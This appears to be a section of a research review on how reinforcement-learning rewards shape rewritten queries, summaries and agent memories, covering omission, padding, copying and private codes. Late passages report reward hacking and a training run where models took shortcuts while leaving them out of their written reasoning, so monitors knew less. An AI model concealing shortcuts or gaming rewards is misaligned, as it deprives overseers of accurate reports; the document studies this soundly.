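The method keeps the imitation short so that the rewriter learns the copy's regular patterns and few of its irregular ones. On the same French–English–German task, this raised German BLEU by 12.6 points and preserved the English score. Ordinary joint training raised German BLEU by 11.3 points and lowered English BLEU by 10.2, or by 6.0 with a length cap. When Lu and colleagues stopped the method partway and continued with ordinary training, the English deteriorated quickly while the German kept improving, so the rewriter could still increase its reward by moving away from good English.

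Lu and colleagues passed an approximate error signal back through the German model to the rewriter instead of using reinforcement learning. Optimising the same objective can therefore cause the drift even without the noisy trial and error of reinforcement learning.

Mixing human translations into the training also stopped the drift, but the German score was 0.9 or 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning, depending on how much weight the human examples had. Even with seeded iterated learning, the rewriter produced odd English for rare words.

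### Questions that begin "What is name"

In *Ask the Right Questions*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) kept the reader model frozen so that the reader could not learn a new code. Their system, Active Question Answering, rewrote clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The reader, a neural network called BiDAF, received the rewritten clue and a fixed set of search results, and copied a span of words from the results as its answer. The reward was the answer's F1 score.

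The clues were in lower case, with common words such as "the" removed, and averaged 9.6 words. Before reinforcement learning, the rewriter had learned from translations and paraphrases, and it turned the clues into fairly fluent questions averaging 6.3 words. *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018) reports that after reinforcement learning, the rewriter's questions averaged 11.9 words and 99.8% of them began "What is name", an opening the clues never used. Buck and colleagues suggest that the rewriter may use this opening because nearly every answer is a name of some kind. A clue about Gandhi and the author of *War and Peace* became "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?"

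The extra length was mostly padding. Each word in a rewrite occurred about 1.2 times on average, so a typical rewrite had roughly ten different words, or seven without the standard opening. A typical clue had about nine. The trained rewriter's questions were longer than the clues but probably contained fewer of their facts. They still contained more than the short questions from before training, which had about six different words, including words like "who" and "what".

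Buck and colleagues think that repetition helped BiDAF match the question to the right passage. The rewriter also preferred singular nouns, which are more likely to match some form of the word in the search results, and it sometimes invented forms such as "densey" for "dense". BiDAF reads words partly by their letters, so it could still use these invented forms.

These strange questions worked a little better. BiDAF's F1 score on the test set was 34.6 with the original clues, 31.0 with the fluent rewrites and 36.8 with the rewrites produced after reinforcement learning. Writing 20 versions of each question and training another model to choose among the answers raised the score much more, to 45.6. The rewriter also became worse at ordinary paraphrasing, and its BLEU score on a set of image captions fell from 11.4 to 8.6.

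One clue reads "The Cleveland Peninsula is about 40 miles northwest of Ketchikan in this state". The answer is Alaska.

| Version | Text | BiDAF's answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue as the rewriter received it | cleveland peninsula 40 miles northwest ketchikan state | Over 100 tokens, starting with "alaska" | 0.02 |
| Rewrite before reinforcement learning | The cleveland peninsula 40 miles? | About 50 tokens, starting with "ketchikan, alaska" | 0.04 |
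| Rewrite after reinforcement learning | What is name is cleveland peninsula state northwest state state state? | alaska | 1.00 |

The final question omits "40 miles" and "Ketchikan", which were both in the clue. The rewriter was already dropping "Ketchikan" before reinforcement learning, along with "northwest" and "state". The reward led it to remove "40 miles", restore "northwest", and use "state" four times. Someone who compared only the clue and the final question would have attributed both losses to the reward.

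All three answers included Alaska, and the low scores came from the extra words around it. Repeating "state" probably led BiDAF to treat the answer as the name of a state, so it returned only one word. The distance and the town were unnecessary for this question and this reader model, but a user who then asked which town was nearby would need the missing town name.

In a more worrying example, the answer to the clue "utah jazz retired 12 jersey" is John Stockton, the basketball player who wore number 12. Given the original clue, BiDAF answered Karl Malone. It gave the same wrong answer to the trained rewriter's preferred question, which omitted the number. But it answered correctly when given another of the rewriter's versions, which also omitted the number. If that version had come up in training, it would have earned the full reward and reinforced dropping the only word that identified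 the player.

In some runs, the rewriter learned to discard the question entirely and write the same meaningless text for every clue. It still earned a reasonable score because BiDAF could often pick a likely answer from the search results alone. This was weak optimisation, since better policies clearly existed under the same reward. A bonus for varied output usually prevented it. Buck and colleagues also describe a safer strategy, changing the clue as little as possible. BiDAF had trained on the original clues, so a near-copy was sure to do about as well as the original.

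### When copying earns the reward

Search-query rewriters often settle on the safe strategy of copying the query. *SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite queries for a dense retriever, a search system that turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and looks for documents whose numbers are close to the query's. The reward was NDCG@10, which measures how many relevant documents appear in the top ten results and gives more credit for higher positions. When Wang and colleagues reproduced earlier methods, the rewriters tended to copy the user's query word for word.

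They give two reasons. The first is that the retriever already did well with the original queries, so copying was a safe choice. The second is that many retrievers were trained on the same public benchmarks and are sensitive to phrasing, so even a sensible rewrite can lower the score. In one of the earlier methods, the model was also instructed to leave a query unchanged if it couldn't improve it.

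Wang and colleagues changed that instruction to encourage rewriting, and then added a penalty of 0.02 for an exact copy. These are the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document:

| Training | Share of queries changed | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to keep good queries | 50.9% | 0.671 |
| Instruction to explore | 95.1% | 0.694 |
| Instruction to explore, with a penalty for copying | 99.8% | 0.692 |

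Wang and colleagues describe the copying as reward hacking, but it doesn't fit the definition used here, because copying a query doesn't make the search worse. The new instruction raised the score without any change to the reward. Better rewrites therefore already earned a higher reward, but the model hadn't learned to produce them. Adding the penalty then lowered the score slightly. Some queries were probably best left unchanged, and for those the penalty made the reward less accurate. The model could also avoid the penalty by changing a single character.

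Content recall also can't be the only measure of a rewriter, because a rewriter that copies the source keeps every fact but contributes nothing.

### Queries that grow

Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on several kinds of search in *DeepRetrieval*, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues reproduced. Their results support the explanation for copying. On three benchmarks, the dense retriever had already seen the training questions, and the trained rewriter helped little. On HotpotQA, the score rose from 70.0 to 70.1. Rewrites by GPT-4o, without training for the task, lowered the same retriever's score on a fact-checking benchmark from 82.5 to about 73. With BM25, a retriever that matches words, the trained rewriter raised the score on the fact-checking benchmark from 44.2 to 66.4.

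The largest gains were on PubMed, a search engine for medical papers. The reward depended on recall, the share of the relevant papers that appeared in the first 3,000 results. Recall was 10.4% with the original queries and 65.1% with the trained rewriter's queries. This model wrote reasoning before each query, and the reasoning became shorter during training.

When Jiang and colleagues removed the reasoning step, the queries kept getting longer. They describe the model as expanding its queries indiscriminately and settling into a worse solution, with a recall of 51.9%. The reward measured the same thing with and without reasoning, so it can't by itself explain the difference in length. But it did little to discourage long queries, because adding alternative terms can bring in more papers, and irrelevant papers do no harm until they push relevant ones out of the first 3,000. The comparison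 isn't entirely fair to the model without reasoning, because its long outputs made training over eight times slower and the researchers stopped training early.

In tests where the rewriter had to find a passage containing the answer to a question, it often added its own guess to the query. It did this for 41.5% of questions in one trivia dataset, 22.1% in a set of real Google queries and 4.6% in a third set, based on Wikipedia passages. Removing the guesses greatly reduced performance on the trivia questions. A correct guess helps to find the right passage, but a wrong one could lead the search towards pages about the wrong person. A measure of omission alone would not detect either kind of guess, because neither is in the source.

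### Reinforcement learning against simple prompting

A rewriter may not need this training. In *Rethinking On-policy Optimization for Query Augmentation*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) compared Jiang and colleagues' method with a prompt that asked a model to write a short imaginary document answering the query. They searched with the query and the document together. The table gives average scores, measured by how often an answer appears in the top 20 passages for the question tests and by NDCG@10 for the general search tests.

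| Test and retriever | Original query | Trained 7B rewriter | Prompted 7B model | Prompted larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, BM25 | 70.2 | 75.6 | 73.9 | 78.2 |
| Questions, dense | 79.9 | 79.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| General search, BM25 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 47.7 | 51.6 |
| General search, dense | 56.0 | 57.5 | 53.9 | 56.6 |

Training beat prompting in all four rows when the models were the same size. GPT-4o-mini, a larger model with no training, beat the trained one on both BM25 tests, and the two were close on the dense tests. Xu and colleagues chose the larger model to make up for the compute used in training.

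Xu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a model to write the imaginary documents. The original query always stayed at the front, so the model could add to it but not delete any of it. For the 7B model, this method scored higher than trained rewriting in three of the four rows and the same in the other. With BM25 on general search, for example, it scored 51.6 instead of 49.0. Keeping the query may have helped, but the new texts were also longer in most cases and contained more guesses. They warn that their experiments can't separate these effects.

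### The effect of the reader model

Rewards for downstream success have now led to several different kinds of text:

| Reader model | What probably earned the reward | Change in the intermediate text |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, finishing a user's text | Fewer distracting sentences | Deleted sections |
| A German translator in training | Signals that it could learn to interpret | A private code with repeated words |
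| BiDAF | Words that matched the search results or named the type of answer | Repetition, with some facts missing |
| A dense retriever familiar with the benchmark | The original phrasing | Copying |
| PubMed | More search terms | Longer queries |

These experiments also differ in their rewriters, tasks and algorithms, so the table can't prove that the reader model caused each change. *SAGE*, for instance, used GRPO, whose length bias can affect a text whatever the reward is.

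Xu and colleagues' data come closer to isolating the effect. They trained the same 7B model with the same method for both kinds of retriever. On the question tests, the model's queries averaged 62 characters when the reward came from BM25 and 110 when it came from a dense retriever. The retriever may not account for the whole gap, because the method used more than one instruction template, including one that asked for search terms and another that asked for an expanded query.

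The retriever also affected whether training helped. When Xu and colleagues trained rewriters to find software tools for an AI agent, the 7B model raised the share of requests for which BM25 found every necessary tool from 29.4% to 30.8%. With a dense retriever, the share fell from 29.6% to 29.4%. They suspect that the rewriter learned to write strings of keywords, which suit BM25's word matching but are less useful to a dense retriever. If so, engineers who replace the search system behind a production rewriter, such as LinkedIn's query generator, may need to retrain the rewriter.

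## Summaries and rewrites that are scored directly

A reward computed from the intermediate text itself does not depend on the reader model, so engineers can replace the search system behind a rewriter without changing the score. But the designers have to define in advance what makes a text good, and a definition that includes accuracy but not completeness can reward omission even more directly than a downstream score does.

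### Accuracy, completeness and length

Suppose a source contains eight facts and the rewriter can state each one in a sentence. Its chances of getting them right, from easiest to hardest, are 99%, 95%, 90%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%. The table gives the expected scores if it states the easiest facts first and its errors are independent.

| Sentences written | Share of sentences that are right (precision) | Chance that all are right | Share of the eight facts stated correctly (recall) | F1 |
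|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.003 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Under a precision reward, the highest-scoring text is a single sentence. A reward for having no errors favors short texts even more strongly. If each sentence independently had a 95% chance of being right, expected precision would be 0.95 at any length, but the chance that ten sentences are all right would be only 0.60.

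Recall never falls as the text grows, so maximising it means including even the sentence that is wrong nine times out of ten. F1 is highest at six sentences, although the sixth is more likely to be wrong than right. In general, another sentence raises the expected F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. Designers who consider an error worse than an omission would want fewer than six sentences.

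A rewriter can also raise precision by adding text. If a text is 77% accurate, adding a sentence that is almost certainly true raises the average, even if the sentence is useless. A precision reward therefore favours safe statements and can make a text longer as well as shorter.

### Rewarding ROUGE

Early summarisers trained by reinforcement learning mostly used ROUGE, the word-matching score, as their reward. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2018), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used a method that Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021), in *RewardsOfSum*, write out as a formula. The model produces one summary by sampling and another by taking the likeliest word at each step. Training then minimises

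−[ ROUGE(sampled) − ROUGE(likeliest) ] × log probability of the sampled summary

Training makes a sample more probable if it scores higher than the model's default output. Paulus and colleagues combined this with training the model to imitate human summaries, which helps keep the text readable. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018) reports in its comparison that ROUGE-1 rose from 38.30 to 39.87 on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Parnell and colleagues later started from a stronger model and gained less on the same kind of articles, from 40.58 to 40.88 at best.

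It was unclear whether readers would notice such gains. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. The rank correlation was 0.26 to 0.29, depending on the version of ROUGE (1 would be perfect agreement). Of the summaries that scored well on ROUGE, human raters considered only about 40% good.

Böhm and colleagues then trained a reward model on the ratings and used it in place of ROUGE as the reward for an existing summariser. ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2, but in a test on 20 articles, people rated the new summaries higher for 75% of the articles and the old ones higher for 15%. Six of the 20 ROUGE-trained summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of those trained with the new reward. The original system scored each new sentence separately against a sentence of the reference,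 so repetition may have lowered the reward only slightly.

The researchers also compared three systems, one of which was a version of the same ROUGE-trained system that only copied sentences. It wrote the longest summaries, at 94.5 tokens, and had the highest ROUGE scores but the lowest human rating, 1.66 out of 3. The researchers attribute its high ROUGE scores to the length of its summaries. The reward can't fully explain the low rating, because another of the three systems was also trained on ROUGE and was rated 2.27.

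### Rewarding supported statements

Counting words is a poor way to detect a false sentence made of the right words. One article in Böhm and colleagues' test reported that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time, after Floyd Mayweather was late for a workout. A generated summary said that Mayweather had made the promise.

An entailment classifier addresses this problem by estimating whether one text supports another. Pasunuru and Bansal used one as a reward, with the human-written summary as the evidence. They noticed that very short sentences could get misleadingly high scores, so they multiplied by a length ratio:

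reward = average entailment score of the sentences × (tokens in the summary / tokens in the reference)

Suppose the reference has 60 tokens. A 6-token summary with an entailment score of 0.9 now gets a reward of 0.09, while a 60-token summary with a score of 0.5 gets 0.50. But the ratio of summary length to reference length has no upper limit, so the corrected reward can favor summaries that are too long. A 120-token summary with a score of 0.3 gets 0.60. In practice, imitation of human summaries probably limited this, and the best system also alternated the entailment reward with a version of ROUGE.

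That version of ROUGE gave more weight to words that resembled answers to reading-comprehension questions, such as names. Summaries from a model trained on it contained 30.9% of the important words in the human summaries, compared with 28.0% before reinforcement learning and 28.8% with ordinary ROUGE. The gain is small, but it shows that a direct reward can make a summariser keep more of the content the reward targets.

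Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used the source article as the evidence and had no length term:

reward = (1 − α) · log P(the source supports the summary) + α · log [ P(summary under the starting model) / P(summary under the trained model) ]

The second part is a KL penalty weighted by α. The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles in two runs, one with α at 0.2 and the other at 0.1. The runs also used different amounts of randomness in sampling, so the penalty doesn't account for every difference between them.

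| | Before reinforcement learning | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Supported, according to the classifier | 64% | 83% | 95% |
| Supported, according to people | 27% | 39% | 57% |
| Salient, according to people | 62% | 71% | 78% |
| Summary words that also appear in the source | 69% | 72% | 75% |

The summaries became up to 18% shorter, and people still judged them better at conveying what mattered. The training data probably explains this. Each example summary was the opening sentence of a BBC article, which often contained information missing from the rest of the article, so the starting model had learned to add unsupported details, and deleting them was correct. On Reddit posts, where the classifier already accepted 94% of the summaries before reinforcement learning, the same method shortened them by only 4%.

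The last row of the table, which Roit and colleagues call coverage, measures how much of the summary's wording comes from the article, not how much of the article's content the summary keeps. A one-word summary copied from the article would score 100%.

Some of the lost details may well have been true. The researchers inspected 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training. In 27 of them, the summary lost a detail. For example, one summary still reported two arrests but dropped "on suspicion of manslaughter". In 13, the wording became vaguer. For example, astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". The raters answered yes or no about salience, so their ratings could easily miss the loss of a minor fact. The researchers don't report how many of the deleted details the source supported.

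With the same classifier and settings, a much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, collapsed to summaries half as long as the human ones. Roit and colleagues suggest that a small starting model is worse at assigning low probability to uninformative summaries, so the KL penalty does less to prevent them. If so, the entailment score favoured saying little at every model size, but the KL penalty was strong enough to counter this only in the larger models.

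### Learning the reward from people

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) relied entirely on human choices to define a good summary. They collected nearly 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and trained a reward model to predict which summary people would prefer. They then trained the summariser to maximise the reward model's score minus a KL penalty.

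The researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary, a standard that also suits intermediate texts. Training made the summaries longer, and human ratings improved most clearly for coverage, which here meant how much of the important information the summary contained. After the researchers adjusted for length, people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

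The reward model was still a proxy. To test how far they could optimise against it, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers on an earlier version, using KL penalties of different strengths. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked more. With further optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. This pattern is known as over-optimisation.

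When the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one with the best score, quality stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, if they selected by ROUGE instead of the reward model. ROUGE matched people's preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised models, but in only about 50%, which is no better than chance, for summaries from the models trained on human feedback. Checking the reward before training would not have revealed this, because ROUGE became less informative as the summaries improved.

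When human editors had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Over-optimising this reward is therefore more likely to add padding than to leave out facts.

Research in 2025 and 2026 has moved towards identifying what drives such changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common. For a summariser, the trait could be leaving out dates. Other work changes the penalty, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with χ² divergence, or combines several rewards so that each limits the others.

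*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That may not help much with summaries, where leaving out a detail can be an honest judgement about what matters, so it is harder to identify as a fault.

### Accuracy and detail in long answers

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, met the problem of precision again when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions at length. They used a system that splits an answer into claims and checks each one with a web search. *T* is the number of claims and *F* is the number that the search supports:

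reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + λ · log(1 + *F*) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's, otherwise 0)

The first term is roughly precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. Answers in the wrong format scored −1. Chen and colleagues write that optimising accuracy alone made the model's answers much shorter and less detailed, since one correct fact is far easier to produce than fifty. But their published comparison, averaged over six sets of questions, doesn't show this effect.

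| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
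| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When the reward was for precision alone, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The model removed more than half of its unsupported claims, but it also added safe claims, many of them less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model that was asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

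The formula penalizes very short answers. The extra 1 in *T* + 1 prevents division by zero, but it also means a single correct claim scores only 0.50, while nine correct claims out of ten score 0.82. At 40 claims the effect is slight, so it can't explain why the answers gained detail.

Detail did fall at an earlier stage of training, from 23.5 supported claims to 17.5, when the model learned to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers. Selecting for accuracy can therefore reduce detail, although reinforcement learning later raised it above its original level.

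Adding the detail term increased the number of facts, but it made the answers worse when the relevance term was left out. The main model sets λ to 0 and relies on the judge. No people rated the answers, so these results depend on the automatic fact checker and on a second language model that compared them.

### Rewards that check for missing content

A rewriter works from a source text, which makes missing information easier to measure. Designers can list the facts to keep before training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this for long answers, using a checklist of facts for each question and a length penalty to discourage redundant text. A checklist rewards only the facts on it, so when there is also a length penalty, including any other fact lowers the score.

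Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2020), in *The Summary Loop*, avoided writing a list by hand. Their system hides important words in the source, and a second model tries to fill the gaps with the summary's help. The content reward is

share of gaps filled correctly with the summary − share filled correctly without it

If the second model fills four of ten gaps without the summary and seven with it, the summary earns 0.3. The researchers also added a reward for fluency and a limit on length. The system learned without example summaries, and it beat earlier systems that did the same by more than two points of ROUGE-1. The passages it copied were about half as long as theirs.

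The test checks only whether the hidden words can be filled in, and these are mostly rare and distinctive. A summary of "The council did not approve the bridge" could leave out "not" and still help to fill in "council" and "bridge". A string of keywords would also score well, so the fluency reward is necessary.

The reward can also undervalue facts that readers need, because the second model can read the rest of the source, while a reader may have only the summary. If the source says "the French capital, Paris", the second model can fill in "Paris" without the summary, so mentioning Paris in the summary adds nothing to the reward. If the summary leaves it out, someone who reads only the summary won't learn which city it was. SumOne, a system for agent memory, uses a related reward based on reconstructing the source.

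Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an On-device Agent for Text Rewriting*, trained a small Google model to rewrite messages on a phone. Their reward checks entailment in both directions and compares the lengths of the two texts. In outline, its main parts are

*P*(source supports rewrite), *P*(rewrite supports source) and length of rewrite / length of source

The first part checks for invented content and the second checks for missing content. If the user is allergic to peanuts and wants a quick dinner, the rewrite "Wants a quick dinner" passes the first check and fails the second. A rewrite that keeps both facts but adds a hospital diagnosis gets the opposite results. *RewriteLM* (2023), a paper on a larger Google rewriting model, had already used both checks to evaluate rewrites. Zhu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved their small model substantially without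 any human preference data.

A rewriter can pass both checks most easily by copying the source, since the copy keeps everything and is exactly the right length. The reward must therefore also favour change, and Zhu and colleagues included a measure of how much the rewrite edits the source. The length ratio can't replace the second check, because a rewriter could drop the allergy and fill the space with pleasantries.

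The two-way check suits rewrites that should keep everything, but a good summary should fail the second part, since nobody can recover a whole article from one sentence. The reward also depends on the classifier's accuracy. In Roit and colleagues' experiment, the classifier accepted 95% of the final summaries and people accepted 57%. A trained rewriter may therefore learn which omissions a classifier misses.

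### A penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking had mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run after Google stopped showing the reasoning to the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

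If the 26% figure reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, with unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to 46 and openly mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. This 10% drop is much smaller than the 61% drop in vocabulary, so the remaining admissions were probably briefer or vaguer. However, the three figures measure different things and may not combine this neatly.

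In one respect, this closely resembles a summary losing content. A score on the text penalized some information, and the model stopped including it even though the facts were still true. Anyone who relied on the reasoning to monitor the model would have known less. Restoring the admissions would have helped the monitor but lowered the reward, so the reward was wrong by the test of restoring deleted content.

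The cause was different, though. A precision reward gives no credit for including a fact, and a per-token penalty can slightly outweigh the credit for including it, whatever the fact is about. The penalty here applied to one kind of content, and the model could avoid it without writing less. The missing information was also about the model's own behaviour, not a source text, so an evaluator would have to inspect the solutions to find out what the reasoning had left out.

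A penalty can lead a model to leave shortcuts out of its written reasoning even if it doesn't target mentions of them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that with a KL penalty, open models learned to hack their tasks while their written reasoning described really solving them. One plausible reason is that the starting model rarely wrote about cheating, so describing the shortcut honestly incurred a larger penalty than describing an ordinary-looking solution.

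## Controlled comparisons of rewards for agent memory

An agent that repairs software or searches the web may take hundreds of steps on one task. Every command, error message and search result is added to its history, which the model rereads at each step. Zhang, Li and colleagues report in *SumOne* (2026) that an agent that kept everything read an average of 4.1 million tokens per coding task. The history can also grow longer than the model can read at once, so many systems replace the older part with a summary. The person who wrote the task doesn't see this summary, and the agent depends on it for everything that follows.

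### Why a lost detail stays lost

In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave one coding agent a limit of 64,000 tokens. When fewer than 10,240 remained, the agent wrote a summary and continued with only that summary, its standing instructions and its last two turns. If it ran out of room again, it wrote the next summary from the previous one and what had happened since.

A detail therefore has to survive every rewrite. If each rewrite keeps it 95% of the time, it has a 36% chance of surviving 20 of them. An agent can sometimes recover what it lost, for instance by opening a file again, which takes time. But it can't recover a user's remark unless the user repeats it.

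Reinforcement learning can train a model to preserve information through hundreds of rewrites of its memory. *MemAgent* (2025) describes a model that reads 8,000 tokens at a time and was trained on sequences of 60,000 tokens, but handled inputs of up to 3.5 million. At that length it must rewrite its memory more than 400 times. If a detail from the beginning had a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite, it would have only about a 1% chance of reaching the end, so for a memory to be useful, the details that matter need a much higher chance of surviving each rewrite.

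The long chain also makes training harder. If the only reward is for the final answer, a failure doesn't show which rewrite dropped the necessary fact.

### Reading a paper in pieces

Jeong and colleagues, whose theorem on lossy summaries appeared earlier, tested this problem with scientific papers. Their summariser, which started as Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each paper in up to 25 chunks of about 500 tokens and rewrote a summary of at most 500 tokens after each chunk. A frozen copy of the starting model then used only the final summary to answer five multiple-choice questions, which the summariser had no access to.

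A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a third of a point, and "insufficient information" earned 0. When the researchers removed this last option, every method scored between 88% and 94%, because a reader that knew a paper's topic could rule out the implausible answers. An untrained summariser with a limit of 100 tokens scored 88.3%, and the best trained one with 500 tokens scored 92.1%. With the option available, the same two scored 7.0% and 66.4%. A reward based on ordinary multiple-choice questions would therefore have barely depended on what the summary kept.

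The simplest training run used only this score, once per paper. MaxIM, the researchers' own method, added two rewards after every chunk:

prediction = average over the answers of [ log *P*(answer | summary) − log *P*(answer | no summary) ]

grounding = average over the summary's tokens of [ log *P*(token | previous summary and new chunk) − log *P*(token | neither) ]

A separate model, the critic, supplies the probabilities. If the critic gives an answer a probability of 0.8 with the summary and 0.25 without it, that answer contributes ln(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16, to the prediction reward. The grounding reward is the safeguard described earlier against invented details.

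Both extra rewards stayed at full strength for the first 45% of training, then fell to zero by 60%. After that, MaxIM trained on the same task reward as the simple version.

| Training | Score, whole paper | Score, early sections | Supported claims in the final summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.30% | 17.35% | 33.0 |
| Task reward only | 54.44% | 32.23% | 47.3 |
| Task reward and prediction | 51.54% | not reported | 49.9 |
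| Prediction and grounding, no task reward | 50.30% | not reported | 63.4 |
| All three (MaxIM) | 66.39% | 48.55% | 54.0 |

The early-section test used its own training papers, and its questions covered only details from chunks 3 to 7, which had to survive at least 13 more rewrites.

The gap between task-only training and MaxIM suggests weak optimisation. The test used the same scoring as the training reward, so summaries that earned more reward existed, but task-only training failed to find them. In the test that restores deleted content, both the training reward and the intended objective would improve. If the reward had been wrong, the training score would have risen while the test score stayed flat or fell.

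Jeong and colleagues blame the sparse feedback. Their discount factor of 0.9 made the sparsity worse, since the first of 20 rewrites received only about 14% of the final reward. But the discount can't be the main cause, because their version of MemAgent's method, which had no discount, scored 52.90%. The feedback also had to reward the right things, not just come more often, because adding only the prediction reward lowered the score by about three points.

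The size of MaxIM's lead depends on when its extra rewards fade. The score was 57.10% when they never faded and about 61% when they faded earlier or later than in the main run. These variants beat task-only training by 3 to 7 points, compared with 12 for the main run. MaxIM also used about 25% more computation and a critic trained on 1,281 other papers. The published margins of error reflect differences between papers, not between repeated training runs, so they don't measure how much the results depend on chance in training.

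### Keeping more and keeping what is useful

Training only on the final answers added content to the summaries within the same limit, raising the number of claims that the paper supported from 33.0 to 47.3. The untrained summariser used about 15 tokens for each supported claim and MaxIM about 9, so the trained texts were denser without being longer.

Even before training, the summariser included only about half of the claims from each of the first five chunks and 15.4% of those from the last five. Jeong and colleagues explain that it avoided overwriting its earlier text, which left little room for the end of the paper. Task-only training raised the figure for the last five chunks to 20.4%, and MaxIM raised it to 26.8%. A higher token limit also helped. The untrained summariser scored 64.32% with a limit of 2,000 tokens, nearly as much as MaxIM with 500.

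The worst loss of content came from imitation. A summariser trained to copy good example summaries ended with only 21.0 supported claims, and 11.6% of its claims contradicted the paper. It had learned to continue from the examples, but in the test it had to continue from its own summaries, so its errors accumulated. It scored 12.47% on the early sections, lower than the untrained model. Someone who saw its summaries only after a later stage of reinforcement learning might have blamed the reward for the lost content.

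Rewarding information without the task reward produced the most supported claims, 63.4, but a lower score than task-only training. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, rated these summaries more useful than the untrained ones in 47.0% of comparisons, compared with 62.5% for task-only training and 72.9% for MaxIM. The extra claims were mostly true, but they took up space needed for the answers. Jeong and colleagues add that a summariser can raise the grounding reward by drifting into a telegraphic style, because the critic assigns such text a low probability without the source.

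The judge's preferences are only a rough guide. It preferred summaries from MemAgent's method to the untrained model's 80.1% of the time, a higher rate than for MaxIM's summaries, but it preferred MaxIM's when it compared the two methods directly.

### A memory that made the assistant worse

In the second experiment, the summariser kept a record of a simulated user in ten fields, such as goals, constraints, mood and patience. A frozen assistant read this record, the previous exchange and the user's new message before replying. A model trained on real conversations with ChatGPT simulated the users, so the researchers knew each user's true state at every turn.

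Jeong and colleagues used what this report calls a direct reward. A model compared the final record with the user's true state and rated the record's accuracy from 1 to 10. The researchers did not use the quality of the conversation as the reward because they worried that a single number would misrepresent it. For the test, GPT-4.1 rated the user's satisfaction in new conversations without seeing the record. An assistant with no record scored 8.58 out of 10, and the table gives differences from that score.

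| Training | Accuracy of the record (the reward) | Satisfaction compared with no record | Supported claims | Contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.32 | −0.09 | 18.7 | 11.0% |
| Task reward only | 8.79 | −0.30 | 23.1 | 7.0% |
| MemAgent's method | 8.98 | −0.28 | 21.0 | 9.4% |
| Prediction and grounding, no task reward | 8.33 | 0.00 | 20.5 | 10.5% |
| All three (MaxIM) | 9.00 | +0.05 | 40.3 | 4.3% |

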